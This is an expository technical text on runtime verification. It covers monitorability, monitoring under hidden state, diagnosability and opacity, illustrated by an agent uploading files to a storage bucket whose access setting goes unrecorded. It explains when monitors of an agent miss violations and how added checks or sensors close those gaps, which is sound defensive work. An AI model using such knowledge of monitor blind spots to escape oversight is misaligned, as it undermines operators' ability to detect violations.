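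The set of verdicts a monitor can still reach may shrink during a run, and Peled and Havelund give an algorithm that tracks it. For example, the rule `check-private ∨ G ¬upload` requires that either the first event is a check that finds the bucket private or the agent never uploads anything. Before the run starts, both "true" and "false" are possible. If the first event is `other`, only "false" remains. From then on, the operator knows that the monitor will either output `?` forever or eventually report "false".

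### Checking a formula in advance

For LTL, a program can decide whether a property is monitorable before anyone deploys the monitor. It builds the monitor and checks whether a verdict is still possible from each reachable state. The property is classically monitorable if a verdict is possible from every reachable state, and weakly monitorable if one is possible from the initial state.

The memory needed to decide whether a property is monitorable depends on how the property is written. Bollig reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete for Büchi automata, which means that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the size of the automaton, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable within that bound. For LTL formulas, the known lower bound is also PSPACE, but the upper bound is EXPSPACE, which allows exponential memory.

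Peled and Havelund state that the LTL problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which would close this gap. Their proof relies on the claim that for any satisfiable ψ, the formula F ψ is monitorable exactly when ψ has a good prefix. This claim is false for ψ = (p ∧ GF p) ∨ (¬p ∧ FG ¬p). This ψ has no good prefix, because a prefix that starts with p may continue without p forever, and one that starts without p may continue with p forever. But every sequence satisfies F ψ. If p holds infinitely often, ψ is true at any step with p, and otherwise ψ is true at any step after the last p. F ψ is therefore monitorable, since its monitor can output "true" before the first event. The lower bound may still be correct, but it needs a different proof.

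Deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property is easier, since that problem is PSPACE-complete. These bounds matter little for a short rule that an engineer checks once.

### Properties with deadlines

Many rules for real systems mention time. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not monitorable, but "every request gets an answer within 745 milliseconds" is, because the monitor can detect a missed deadline. The passage of time can also settle a property when no new event occurs. Grosen and colleagues consider a rule that event a must occur within the first 10 time units and event b must not occur within the first 20. If a occurs at time 3 and c at time 7, the verdict is ? at time 7 and, if no further events occur, true at time 22.

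A timed automaton expresses such rules. It is a finite automaton with clocks that its transitions can test and reset. Grosen and colleagues studied whether an algorithm can decide if a property in this form is monitorable. Both classical and weak monitorability are decidable for deterministic timed Muller automata, which allow at most one run for each timed sequence of events and accept a run according to the set of locations it visits infinitely often. Both are undecidable for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata.

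The positive result works much like the check for LTL. The algorithm computes the states from which the automaton can no longer accept, where the verdict is false. It does the same for the negated property, which yields the states where the verdict is true. Working backwards, it finds all states that can reach either set. Any other state corresponds to an ugly prefix, so the property is classically monitorable if the initial state can't reach such a state. The negation is easy to obtain because a deterministic Muller automaton needs only a different acceptance condition. (In October 2025 the authors corrected an error in this proof, and the result stands.)

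The negative result uses a known undecidable problem, whether a given nondeterministic timed automaton accepts every finite timed sequence. Grosen and colleagues add a new event, #, to such an automaton. If # comes after a sequence that the original automaton accepts, the new automaton accepts every continuation. If # comes after any other sequence, the new automaton accepts only if # recurs infinitely often, which no finite prefix can determine. An ugly prefix exists exactly when the original automaton rejects some sequence, so an algorithm for classical monitorability would solve the undecidable problem. A related construction covers weak monitorability.

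For deterministic automata, Grosen and colleagues can also give a lower bound on the wait when the verdict is ?. Suppose b must occur between time 20 and time 40, and the only event so far is an a at time 5.1. The verdict can't become true for at least another 14.9 time units, or false for at least another 34.9, so there is no point in querying the monitor until 14.9 units have passed. If both bounds are infinite, the operator can switch the monitor off. The same method gives the minimum number of further events needed before a verdict is possible. These are only lower bounds, so a verdict may still never come.

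For nondeterministic automata, no algorithm can compute such bounds in general, but an algorithm can decide whether the verdict "false" is possible within a given number of events.

A monitor cannot, in general, compute even the current verdict from a nondeterministic automaton for the property alone. It also needs an automaton for the negation. For a property written in metric interval temporal logic, which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL, an engineer can build both automata by translating the formula and its negation. Monitors for such formulas therefore exist, but Grosen and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can decide classical monitorability from the two automata.

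## What changes when part of the state is hidden from the monitor?

The monitors so far, with or without deadlines, have read a trace that records pub at every step. In the original storage bucket example, the trace doesn't include pub, so the monitor is missing part of the past as well as the future.

Let AP be the set of all propositions and AP_a the set of those visible to an observer a. Each step σ of an execution is the set of propositions true at that step, and Bollig's observation function is obs_a(σ) = σ ∩ AP_a. Applying obs_a to every step of an execution gives its trace, which has the same number of steps.

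For the bucket, AP_a contains the six events but not pub. Since only upload and other leave the value of pub free, there are eight possible steps, which produce six observations. If outsiders can change the bucket as they like between steps, a trace in which k of the events are upload or other could come from 2^k executions. The trace from the first bucket table (close, check-private, upload, check-private) has one such event, and the two executions in that table are the only ones that produce it.

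Outsiders have this complete freedom throughout what follows. Restricting them changes the results, sometimes a great deal.

### Verdicts as knowledge

Let S be the set of executions that the system and its environment can produce, and let u be the trace after k steps. An execution is compatible with u if its first k steps produce u. The verdict on a property φ after u is

- true if every execution in S that is compatible with u satisfies φ;
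- false if no execution in S that is compatible with u satisfies φ;
- ? otherwise.

Bollig writes this in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, where an observer "knows" a statement if it holds in every situation that the observer can't distinguish from the actual one. Knowing in this sense doesn't require belief or reasoning. The verdict is true when the observer knows that the execution satisfies φ, and false when the observer knows that it doesn't.

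LTL3 is the special case in which the observer sees every proposition and S contains every possible sequence. The true and false verdicts are still final when part of the state is hidden, because a further event can only remove executions from the compatible set.

A monitor can sometimes infer a hidden proposition from visible ones. In an example of Bollig's, an error e is invisible, and the system idles for some time before it takes one of two paths. On one path, e occurs together with a visible signal r, and r then continues forever. On the other, a visible signal s continues forever and e never occurs. The verdict on F e therefore becomes true at the first r and false at the first s, even though e is never observed. This inference is possible because the model S ties e to r and s. If S allowed e and r to occur independently, neither signal would provide any information about e.

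### Two reasons for an inconclusive verdict

The compatible executions can differ in their future steps, in the hidden part of their past steps, or in both. To separate these two differences, suppose the monitor were given the missing values of pub for all the steps so far. If the verdict would be ? for every possible set of values, only the future is missing. If the verdict would be true or false for every possible set, only the hidden state is missing.

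| Property | Trace so far | Verdict | If the past values of pub were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: G ¬pub | close, check-private | ? | still ?, because someone may open the bucket later |
| X pub (the bucket is public at step 2) | close, other | ? | true or false at once |
| B: G(upload → ¬pub) | close, upload | ? | false if the bucket was public at step 2, otherwise still ? |

An operator who sees only the ? can't tell these cases apart, but they call for different responses. In the first row, it makes sense to keep monitoring. In the second, the operator needs a better record, because no later event can resolve the uncertainty. Outsiders can change the bucket, so its state at step 3 doesn't reveal its state at step 2.

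### Executions that no monitor can tell apart

Suppose S contains two executions w and w′ with the same infinite trace, and w satisfies φ while w′ violates it. Both executions are compatible with every finite prefix u of that trace. The verdict after u can't be true, because w′ violates φ, and it can't be false, because w satisfies φ. The verdict is therefore ? after every finite prefix.

The same holds for every sound monitor, regardless of its memory or algorithm. A monitor's output depends only on the trace, so it is the same for w and w′. If the output were ever true, it would be wrong for w′, and if it were ever false, it would be wrong for w.

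The two bucket executions are such a pair if both continue with the same steps, for instance by repeating check-private forever. The first satisfies A and B and the second violates both, so no prefix of their common trace determines whether either property holds.

Waiting can resolve uncertainty about the future, but here the verdict stays inconclusive after every prefix. Ending the run doesn't help either if two finished executions have the same trace and only one satisfies the property. LTLf assigns true or false to each finished execution, but the monitor can't determine from the trace which one took place.

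*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of this kind to show that a monitor with a deadline must be allowed to abstain if an adversary can suppress messages.

Whether a monitor can distinguish two systems depends on the instrumentation. *Monitoring for Silent Actions* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2017) compares two servers that receive a request and send an answer. Before answering, one of them also copies the request and keeps trying to upload the copy until it succeeds. A monitor that receives only requests and answers can't distinguish the servers, but it can if it also receives a blank event for every internal step, even though these events don't reveal what the steps do. The paper also studies instrumentation that reports that some internal steps happened, but not how many.

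The bucket example can illustrate both kinds of report. Suppose the cloud service sent a notice whenever the access setting changed, without giving the new value. Because pub has only two values, a monitor that had once seen the bucket private could work out every later value by counting notices. If the service instead merged several changes into one notice, the monitor could not tell how many changes had occurred, so it would not know the value of pub until the next check.

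If there is no such pair, all executions with the same trace agree on φ, so φ is in effect a property of traces. That leaves the classical question of whether a finite prefix is enough to settle φ. For example, GF check-private mentions only recorded events, but no finite trace settles it.

### Monitorability for a system, an observer and a property

Bollig calls a property φ monitorable for a system S and an observer a if every trace prefix u that S can produce has a finite continuation v such that S can also produce uv and the verdict after uv is true or false. This is close to the classical definition, but monitorability now depends on the system and the observer as well as the property. F e is monitorable in the example with the signals r and s, because one of them can always come next. If e is hidden and the system allows every sequence, F e never gets a verdict, so it isn't monitorable.

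For a system given as a Büchi automaton and a property in LTL, an algorithm can decide whether the property is monitorable.

1. Combine the system's automaton with the formula, so that each state also records whether the execution satisfies φ. The answer can depend on the future, so the automaton guesses it, and the acceptance condition excludes runs with wrong guesses. Then delete every state from which no accepting run exists.

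2. Build a knowledge monitor for φ. It reads the trace and keeps a belief set, which is the set of all states the combined automaton could be in. For each new event, it follows every transition whose visible part matches the event. It accepts when every state in the belief set is marked as satisfying φ.

3. Build a second knowledge monitor in the same way for ¬φ.

4. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces S can produce, and form its product with the two knowledge monitors.

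5. For each product state that a possible trace can reach, search for a path along possible traces to a state where one of the knowledge monitors accepts. The property is monitorable if such a path exists in every case.

The last step is an ordinary search in a finite graph. The two knowledge monitors also give the runtime monitor, which outputs true when the first accepts, false when the second accepts, and ? otherwise. The belief sets require the most computation, since an automaton with n states has 2^n sets of states. Bollig's logic also allows formulas about what an observer knows, including what one observer knows about another's knowledge. Each level of nesting can add another exponential, so no fixed number of exponentials bounds the computation in general. A, B and C are plain LTL and need only one level.

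Under this definition, an observer who sees more may, oddly, have fewer monitorable properties. The property GF check-private ∨ F shutdown from the previous section is an example if the shutdown switch may have been broken from the start, in which case no shutdown ever happens. An observer who can't see whether the switch works must always allow for a shutdown as the next event, which would make the property true, so the property is monitorable for this observer. An observer who sees that the switch is broken knows that the property now depends only on GF check-private, which no finite trace can settle, so it isn't monitorable for them. Seeing more never takes away a verdict that a less informed monitor has reached, but the definition only requires that a verdict still be possible as far as the observer can tell, and the actual execution may already have ruled it out.

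### The bucket when anyone can change it

With unrestricted outsiders, S contains every sequence of the eight possible steps. This simplifies the belief sets because any full prefix can continue in any way. The verdict is therefore true exactly when all full prefixes compatible with the trace are good, and false exactly when all of them are bad. The monitor can run the LTL3 monitor on all of these prefixes at once by tracking the set of states the LTL3 monitor could be in.

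The table does this for an agent that checks the bucket, uploads a file, checks again, and then finds the bucket public.

| Recorded event | LTL3 verdicts on A across compatible prefixes | Verdict on A | LTL3 verdicts on B across compatible prefixes | Verdict on B | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| check-private | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| upload | ?, false | ? | ?, false | ? | ? |
| check-private | ?, false | ? | ?, false | ? | ? |
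| check-public | false | false | ?, false | ? | ? |

**Property A** (the bucket is never public) remains monitorable. After any trace, the next event can be open or check-public, and either one means the bucket is public at that step, so the verdict is then false for every compatible execution. As before, the verdict can't become true while the run is open-ended.

However, the monitor no longer detects every violation of A. When pub was in the trace, the first public step gave the verdict false. Now a colleague can open the bucket during an upload and close it before the next check. If all later checks find the bucket private and the agent never opens it, the verdict stays ? forever. A is still a safety property, so every execution that violates it has a bad prefix. But that prefix consists of full steps, while the monitor receives only its trace, and a harmless execution may produce the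 same trace. Monitors can detect every violation of a safety property only if they observe everything the property mentions.

A verdict of false on A is reliable but not very specific. After check-public, the monitor can soundly report that the bucket was public at that step, but not who made it public or when.

**Property B** (no upload goes into a public bucket) is not monitorable. Any trace prefix u is compatible with an execution in which the bucket was private at every upload so far. If that execution continues forever with no more uploads, it satisfies B, so the verdict after u isn't false. If it instead continues with an upload into a public bucket, it violates B, so the verdict isn't true either. This holds for every prefix, so every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. B therefore isn't even weakly monitorable, although it is a safety property and its monitor would catch every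 violation if pub were recorded.

The result holds even for traces that a human reviewer would call violations. Suppose the agent opens the bucket itself and uploads a file in the very next step. A sound monitor can't report a violation, because an outsider may have closed the bucket between the two steps. Such a quick change is unlikely, but the model allows it, and a true or false verdict has to be correct for every execution in the model. This is a good reason to doubt that the unrestricted model suits most buckets, but the unrestricted model is still the only safe choice for someone who knows nothing about the outsiders.

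In research on confidentiality, the same situation counts as a success. Bollig calls a secret event opaque if the observer can never know that it has happened. An upload into a public bucket is opaque to an observer of the bucket's trace. A stronger, two-sided version of opacity also requires that the observer can never know that the event hasn't happened. The bucket example doesn't meet this requirement before the first upload, because the trace then rules out a violation. From the first upload on, the observer can't know whether a violation has happened.

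**Property C** (every upload comes straight after a check that found the bucket private) can be monitored as before. It depends only on recorded events, so executions with the same trace either all satisfy it or all violate it, and the monitor reports every violation at the upload that causes it. But C still doesn't imply B, as the second execution in the first bucket table shows.

Testing only the combined rule can hide the problem. The conjunction B ∧ C is monitorable because any trace can continue with other and then upload, which violates C and therefore the conjunction. However, the monitor can never report a violation that comes from B alone. It is safer to test each rule separately as well.

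### After the run has ended

Once the log marks the end of the run, no future events remain, so only the hidden state can make the verdict inconclusive. The verdict is true if every finished execution with this trace satisfies the property, false if none does, and inconclusive (?) otherwise.

| Property | True at the end if | False at the end if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | every event was close or check-private | open or check-public occurred | ? |
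| B | the agent uploaded nothing | never | ? |
| C | every upload came straight after check-private | some upload didn't | no other case |

For A, a single other event prevents a verdict of true, since the bucket may have been public at that step. Even a verdict of true covers only the recorded steps. If someone makes the bucket public and then private again between two consecutive steps, the execution doesn't include the change, because pub has a value only at steps.

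If a run ends without any uploads, B holds trivially and the verdict becomes true. Until the run ends, the verdict is ? only because an upload might still follow. If the run includes at least one upload, the verdict on B is ? even after the run ends, and further study of the log cannot settle it. Only the agent uploads files in this example, so nothing outsiders do to the bucket after the run can change whether B held. The verdict depends on information that existed at the moment of each upload but that nobody recorded.

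Hidden state limits what reading a log afterwards can achieve. Ferrando and Malvone's *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* states that offline monitoring allows "more thorough and precise evaluations" than monitoring a live system. An offline tool does have more time and the whole trace to analyse, but it still can't tell indistinguishable executions apart, because they leave the same log.

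### Absent is not false

Standard monitors read a missing proposition as false, which is unsafe once pub is hidden. For example, F(upload ∧ ¬pub) means that at least one upload goes into a private bucket. The trace never contains pub, so a standard monitor outputs true at the first upload, even if the bucket is public at every upload. This verdict is final and may be wrong. A monitor for B with the same defect would treat every upload as harmless.

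Ferrando and Malvone avoid this by replacing each proposition p with two, written here as p⁺ ("p is visibly true") and p⁻ ("p is visibly false"). If neither is in the event, the monitor has no information about p. They first rewrite the formula so that negation applies only to single propositions, then replace p with p⁺ and ¬p with p⁻. In the bucket example, pub⁺ appears at open and check-public, pub⁻ appears at close and check-private, and neither appears at upload or other.

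Their own method represents hidden information as a relation between propositions that the monitor can't tell apart. In their case study, a simulated rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility, and the monitor sometimes can't distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain. The two propositions then share one pair of markers. The positive marker appears if both a cut and a stain are present, the negative marker appears if neither is, and no marker appears if only one is.

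A formula on a complete trace now has one of three values: satisfied, violated or undefined. The monitor gives one of six verdicts, depending on which of these values are still possible.

| Verdict | Values still possible | Bucket example |
|---|---|---|
| true | satisfied | F ¬pub after close |
| false | violated | G ¬pub after check-public |
| undefined | undefined | X pub after close, upload |
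| ?, never false | satisfied, undefined | F ¬pub after upload |
| ?, never true | violated, undefined | G ¬pub after upload |
| ? | all three | G ¬pub after close |

The verdicts in the last three rows give an operator more information than a plain ?. After close, the verdict on A is ?. After an upload, it changes to "?, never true", because the monitor has missed a value of pub that it would need to confirm A. This change shows that hidden state has begun to affect the verdict. If the verdict is "undefined", the operator can switch off the monitor.

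"Never true" means that the monitor will never give the verdict "true", even if the property holds. The bucket may have been private all along, in which case A holds so far and may hold forever.

In the later paper's version of the rover example, a standard monitor makes both kinds of mistake on the same trace. The rover passes a barrel with a cut and moves on to the next. The monitor doesn't detect the cut, so it outputs true for a formula requiring the rover to move on from an undamaged barrel at some point. The rover also turns back because of gamma radiation. The monitor can't distinguish this from other radiation, so it outputs false for the rule that the rover must not turn back without gamma radiation. With the doubled propositions, the first verdict becomes "?, never false" and the second becomes "?, never true". Ferrando and Malvone suggest that the rover could respond to the first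 by taking another picture.

They also prove that whenever their monitor outputs true or false, a monitor with full information outputs the same verdict. The converse fails because of the hidden state. If the bucket is public for the first time at an upload, a monitor with full information outputs false on A, while theirs outputs "?, never true".

### Where the two approaches disagree

Ferrando and Malvone evaluate a formula from the bottom up, starting with the value of each proposition, while Bollig's verdict compares whole executions. The difference is clearest for p ∨ ¬p with p hidden. Every execution satisfies this formula, so Bollig's verdict is true from the start. In the bottom-up evaluation, the formula becomes p⁺ ∨ p⁻. If the first event contains neither p⁺ nor p⁻, both disjuncts are undefined, so the whole formula is undefined.

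Rules that distinguish cases can have the same structure as p ∨ ¬p, a formula nobody would monitor. Suppose one team requires that an upload into a public bucket be followed immediately by close, and another team requires the same for a private bucket. If the agent uploads a file and then does something other than close, it has broken one of the two rules, but nobody can tell which. The knowledge verdict on their conjunction is therefore false. The bottom-up evaluation leaves each rule undefined at the upload and gives "?, never true", so the monitor doesn't report a violation that the trace proves.

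The rover's markers lose information in a similar way. If an event contains neither marker for the pair "cut or stain", there must be either a cut or a stain, but not both, because otherwise one of the markers would appear. "There is a cut or a stain" is therefore certainly true, but its bottom-up value is undefined.

The bottom-up monitor can also leave a verdict open when it can no longer be reached, because it doesn't use a model of the system. For B, it gives "?, never true" after the first upload, which leaves false as a possible later verdict. But a false verdict would require an upload event with pub⁺, and the bucket example has none. Bollig's procedure uses the system model and finds that no verdict on B is possible.

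However, Ferrando and Malvone's method is easier to add to existing tools. It uses the standard construction from formula to automaton, adds a third automaton for the undefined case, and needs neither a system model nor belief sets over hidden states. Its true and false verdicts are sound. If each hidden proposition appears only once in a rule, examples like the two teams' rules can't arise, and this simpler method may be good enough. For rules with several cases, the knowledge semantics can find violations that the simpler method misses.

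### Monitors that pay to see more

Neither method can recover information that isn't in the trace, so the remaining option is to add more to it. Ferrando and Malvone propose a "rational monitor" that can use limited resources to see more. Each group of indistinguishable propositions requires a certain amount of these resources to tell its members apart. The monitor assigns each group a value based on how prominently its members appear in the formula, then chooses the selection of groups with the highest total value within the resource limit. This is the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items.

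An active monitor chooses which distinctions to observe once, before the run. A reactive monitor chooses again in each time window and drops the parts of the formula that it has already settled. In one example, separating cuts from stains costs 2, separating the types of radiation costs 3, and the budget is 3. The property holds if no inspected barrel ever has a cut or if there is never gamma radiation at a barrel, so detecting a violation requires evidence against both conditions. An active monitor can't make both distinctions within the budget. A reactive monitor with two-step windows separates the types of radiation in the first window and refutes the radiation condition, then separates cuts from stains in the second and refutes the cut condition. It succeeds because there is also a cut at a barrel in the second window, and it would have missed a cut that appeared only in the first.

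In the bucket example, a monitor that could read pub at the same step as every upload would detect every violation of B. Reading pub one step earlier would only add another check, since an outsider could still change the bucket before the upload. Reading it one step later would have the same problem, because the bucket could change after the upload and the monitor can't recover a past value that nobody recorded.

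The proposed payoffs don't account for this timing. They depend on the structure of the formula, so an atom under X, for example, counts half. For B, pub matters only at uploads, so a monitor should use its budget to read pub at those steps. This requires the system either to signal each upload before it happens or to return the bucket's state as part of the upload.

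## Will a hidden violation ever be detected?

Monitorability is a weak guarantee for a safety rule because it requires only that a verdict remain possible. Property A (the bucket is never public) is monitorable even with unrestricted outsiders, yet its monitor can miss violations. The owner of the files needs a stronger guarantee that if the bucket ever becomes public, the monitor will report it, preferably soon.

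Control engineers call this guarantee diagnosability. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory to the early 1990s, when Ford wanted to detect faulty components in running cars and Johnson Controls wanted to do the same in heating and ventilation systems. A valve could stick in a place with few sensors, so engineers had to infer the fault from a model of the system and the available readings. Their models represent each fault as an event that the observer can't see. In 1995, Meera Sampath and colleagues defined such a fault as diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence with certainty within a bounded number of later events.

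### Diagnosability as a formula

Bollig expresses a version without the bound in epistemic logic:

G(fault → F K P fault)

Here K φ means that the observer knows φ, and P φ means that φ holds now or held at an earlier step (P is written O in the table of LTL operators). In words, whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows at that step or a later one that a fault has occurred. The observer doesn't have to know when it occurred, and the fault may be over by then. To require detection within D steps, one replaces F with D copies of X.

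The formula describes the system and its observer, so an engineer can check it against a model before anything runs. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, prove that the bounded version holds exactly when a "D-delay diagnoser" exists. This is a function from trace prefixes to alarms that never raises an alarm on a fault-free prefix and keeps the alarm on from D steps after every fault. Such a diagnoser is a sound monitor that reports every violation within D steps, so it is also violation-complete, which only requires reporting every violation after finitely many steps. If a D-delay diagnoser exists, the belief-set monitor for "a fault has occurred" is one.

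### Four small systems

Bollig illustrates the definition with four systems. The observer sees the signals p and r but not the error e. Each system can run without an error, in which case it produces p forever. The systems differ in what happens when an error occurs.

| System | A run with an error | Is the error diagnosable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p for a while, then p and e together, p once more, then r forever | yes, after two steps |
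| 2 | p for a while, then p and e together, then p forever | no |
| 3 | p for a while, then e alone, then p forever | yes, immediately |
| 4 | p for a while, then p and e together, p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | yes, but with no bound on the delay |

In system 1, r appears only after an error, and always two steps later. In system 2, the trace is p forever with or without an error, so no observer can detect an error.

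System 3 is diagnosable only because the observer counts steps. At the error, the observer sees a step with no signal, which never happens in an error-free run. If a logger dropped empty steps to save space, the trace would be p repeated forever, and the error could not be detected.

In system 4, r eventually follows every error, but there is no limit on how many steps p can continue first. This guarantee is of little use to an operator, since a thousand steps without r are no evidence that the system is free of errors. Detection is guaranteed without a time limit only because the model rules out an infinite wait but allows every finite one. Bollig notes that if every infinite path through a finite-state model counts as a possible execution, eventual detection implies detection within a fixed bound.

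### Searching for two executions with the same trace

Sampath and colleagues tested for diagnosability by constructing the diagnoser, which can be exponentially larger than the system. In the early 2000s, two groups independently found a much cheaper test. As Lafortune and colleagues explain, a fault is undiagnosable if two executions look the same and only one of them contains it, so it is enough to search for such a pair:

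1. Take two copies of the system. Give the first a flag that records whether a fault has occurred, and delete every faulty step from the second.
2. Run the copies side by side, allowing a joint step only if the observer would see the same thing in both.
3. Search for a reachable cycle of joint steps on which the flag is set.

If there is such a cycle, repeating it forever gives a faulty and a fault-free execution with the same trace, so no monitor can detect that fault. If there is none, the ambiguity after a fault must end before any pair of states repeats. A system with n states has n² pairs, so the observer learns of every fault within n² steps. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) gives the same quadratic size for the paired system, so the test takes polynomial time. The test doesn't produce the diagnoser, which may be exponentially large.

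In the classical theory, unlike in the bucket example, unobservable events leave no entry in the trace, not even an empty step. The usual versions of the test then assume that the system never stops and that it never runs forever without a recorded event. Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, shows that a 2011 algorithm published as not needing these assumptions fails on a system that violates them. The 2011 paper also suggested adding an unobservable loop wherever the system can stop, but Zhang shows that this can change whether the system is diagnosable. *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) describes a polynomial test that needs neither assumption.

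The first assumption matters for agents because their runs end. If a colleague opens the bucket and the agent finishes its task at the next step, there may be no later event from which to infer that the bucket was opened.

Detection is also harder when several observers each have part of the record. Bollig and colleagues describe a device whose startup test either succeeds, with a report on one of two channels, or fails silently. Each channel is read by a different observer. When the test fails, neither observer can rule out that the report went to the other channel, so neither ever learns of the failure. Someone reading both channels would know immediately. An operator who has an agent's log and a cloud provider's log should therefore merge them before monitoring, if possible. Keeping them apart also makes the analysis harder. Zhang points out that deciding whether at least one of several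 observers will detect every fault is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial algorithm is unlikely.

### Openings between two checks

For property A, the fault is any step at which the bucket is public. The two indistinguishable executions in the first bucket table show that this fault isn't diagnosable when outsiders are unrestricted.

Some openings can still be detected. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, who worked on fault detection for spacecraft, argue in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) that real systems are rarely diagnosable in every execution. For example, nobody can tell whether a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to switch it on. They therefore define "trace diagnosability" for single occurrences of a fault. In the bucket example, an opening is trace-diagnosable if the agent makes it with open or if the bucket is still public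 at a check. Bozzano and colleagues also call a diagnoser maximal if it raises the alarm whenever the observations justify it. The belief-set monitor for A is maximal, so a better algorithm wouldn't catch any of the openings it misses.

The formula for diagnosability does not require each repeated fault to be detected separately. Once the observer knows that the bucket has been public, it continues to know this, so every later opening counts as detected. This is enough for A, because a single opening violates it permanently. An operator who wants a separate report of each opening needs an alarm that covers only recent steps. Bozzano and colleagues provide a pattern for this, in which the alarm must come on within d steps of a fault and may be on only if a fault occurred within the last d steps.

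### How often does the agent have to check?

An opening escapes detection if it fits between two checks. The owner can rule this out with two conditions, one on the agent and one on everyone else. Let m be a number of steps, and suppose that

- any m consecutive steps include at least one check;
- whenever the bucket becomes public, it stays public for at least m consecutive steps.

If an opening starts at step s, the bucket is public at every step from s to s + m − 1. These are m consecutive steps, so one of them is a check. Checks are accurate, so the result of that check is check-public. The monitor therefore detects every opening within its first m steps.

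For m = 5, the agent might check at steps 5, 10, 15 and so on.

| Steps at which the bucket is public | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | found at step 10, the fifth public step |
| 8 to 12 | found at step 10, the third public step |
| 10 to 14 | found at step 10, the first public step |
| 6 to 9 | missed |

The last opening is one step too short to satisfy the second condition. If the model allows openings of four steps, the paired search finds this execution and one in which the bucket stays private, and both can repeat the pattern forever. Checking every four steps would solve the problem. More generally, the interval between checks must be no longer than the shortest opening, and this interval limits the delay. If every opening lasts at least five steps and the agent checks every two steps, the monitor finds each opening by its second step.

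The bucket is still public when the check finds it, so the owner also has a chance to act before the opening ends. *Diagnosability of Repairable Faults* requires the observer to detect each fault before it is repaired. Deciding whether a system meets this requirement is PSPACE-complete, whereas ordinary diagnosability can be tested in polynomial time.

The argument can fail at the start and end of a run. An opening that began before the run may have only a step or two left, and one that begins near the end may still be in progress when the agent stops. Making a check the first and last event of the run will detect both. The agent can also hide an opening by accident. If a colleague opens the bucket at step 6 and the agent runs a routine close at step 8, the opening has lasted two steps and no check has detected it. The agent should check immediately before every close.

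Steps are also a poor measure of how long a colleague leaves a bucket public. An agent may take two hundred steps in ten minutes, or wait an hour between steps for someone's approval. In a real deployment, it makes more sense to state both conditions in minutes and have a scheduler run the checks, whether or not the agent is active. Shorter intervals use more resources, a trade-off that *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) describes for safety monitors that sample a physical system. The interval can also vary. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023) studies monitors that choose their next observation time based on earlier observations, up to a maximum gap. For the bucket, that gap must not exceed the shortest time it is left public.

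The first condition concerns recorded events, so a monitor can verify it from the trace. The second is an assumption about other people, which a trace can refute but never confirm. For example, a private, a public and another private result at three consecutive steps would refute it.

A monitor that detects every opening can still miss violations of property B (no upload goes into a public bucket). Suppose m = 5, checks find the bucket private at step 5 and public at step 10, and the agent uploads a file at step 7. The opening may have begun at step 6 or at step 8, so the monitor can't determine whether the file went into a public bucket. If the check at step 10 had found the bucket private, the upload would have been safe, because no opening of five steps fits between the two checks. Under the two conditions, the monitor can therefore clear many uploads after the fact, but some violations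 remain unproven.

### When the observer must never find out

Opacity is the opposite condition, a confidentiality requirement that an observer never learn that a secret event has occurred. Bollig writes it as G ¬K P secret.

Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability. A fault is undiagnosable if at least one occurrence can go undetected, but a secret is opaque only if every occurrence goes undetected. If outsiders are unrestricted, openings of the bucket are neither diagnosable nor opaque, because some go undetected and a check reveals others.

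Opacity is harder to check than diagnosability. One pair of executions is enough to show that a fault isn't diagnosable. To show that a secret leaks, an algorithm must find a trace for which every compatible execution contains the secret, so it has to track the whole belief set. There can be exponentially many belief sets, but each fits in polynomial memory and the algorithm can generate them one at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE.

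Bollig proves that it is also PSPACE-hard by reduction from the PSPACE-complete problem of whether a nondeterministic finite automaton accepts every finite word. He turns the automaton into a system whose hidden first step determines whether the secret event occurs. If it occurs, the system then outputs an arbitrary word. Otherwise, the system outputs a word that the automaton accepts. An observer can be sure that the secret event occurred only after seeing a word that the automaton rejects, so the system is opaque exactly when the automaton accepts every word.

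Diagnosability and opacity are easier to check than knowledge formulas in general. Bollig and colleagues show that model checking is EXPSPACE-complete for formulas that combine past and future operators with the knowledge of one observer, even with a single knowledge operator K.

### Choosing what to record

If a fault isn't diagnosable, the designer can add sensors, and will usually want as few as possible. For a finite automaton, the decision problem is whether some set of at most n observable events makes the fault diagnosable. This problem is in NP because the paired test can check a proposed set in polynomial time. Finding a smallest set is probably hard. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems* (2023) cites a paper, co-authored by Lafortune, on the NP-completeness of such sensor-selection problems.

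For timed automata, *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete. It remains PSPACE-complete if the designer may merge events into a limited number of groups that the observer can tell apart, instead of hiding some events completely.

Adding a sensor never makes a diagnosable fault undiagnosable, because more observations can only rule out more executions. Monitorability, by contrast, can be lost when an observer sees more. To choose sensors for diagnosis, a designer can start with every available sensor and try removing them one at a time, keeping each one whose removal would make the fault undiagnosable. This takes one test per sensor. None of the remaining sensors can be removed, but a different, smaller set may exist. With ten candidate sensors, a designer can feasibly test all 1,024 subsets to find the smallest.

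Which sensors are enough also depends on the rule. If every upload returned the bucket's state, that would be enough for B but not for A, because the monitor could still miss the bucket being opened during unrelated work. Checking the access setting once at the start of the run and logging a notice of every later change would be enough for both rules, provided that every notice reaches the log in the right order.

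## What do lost, reordered or corrupted log entries do to verdicts?

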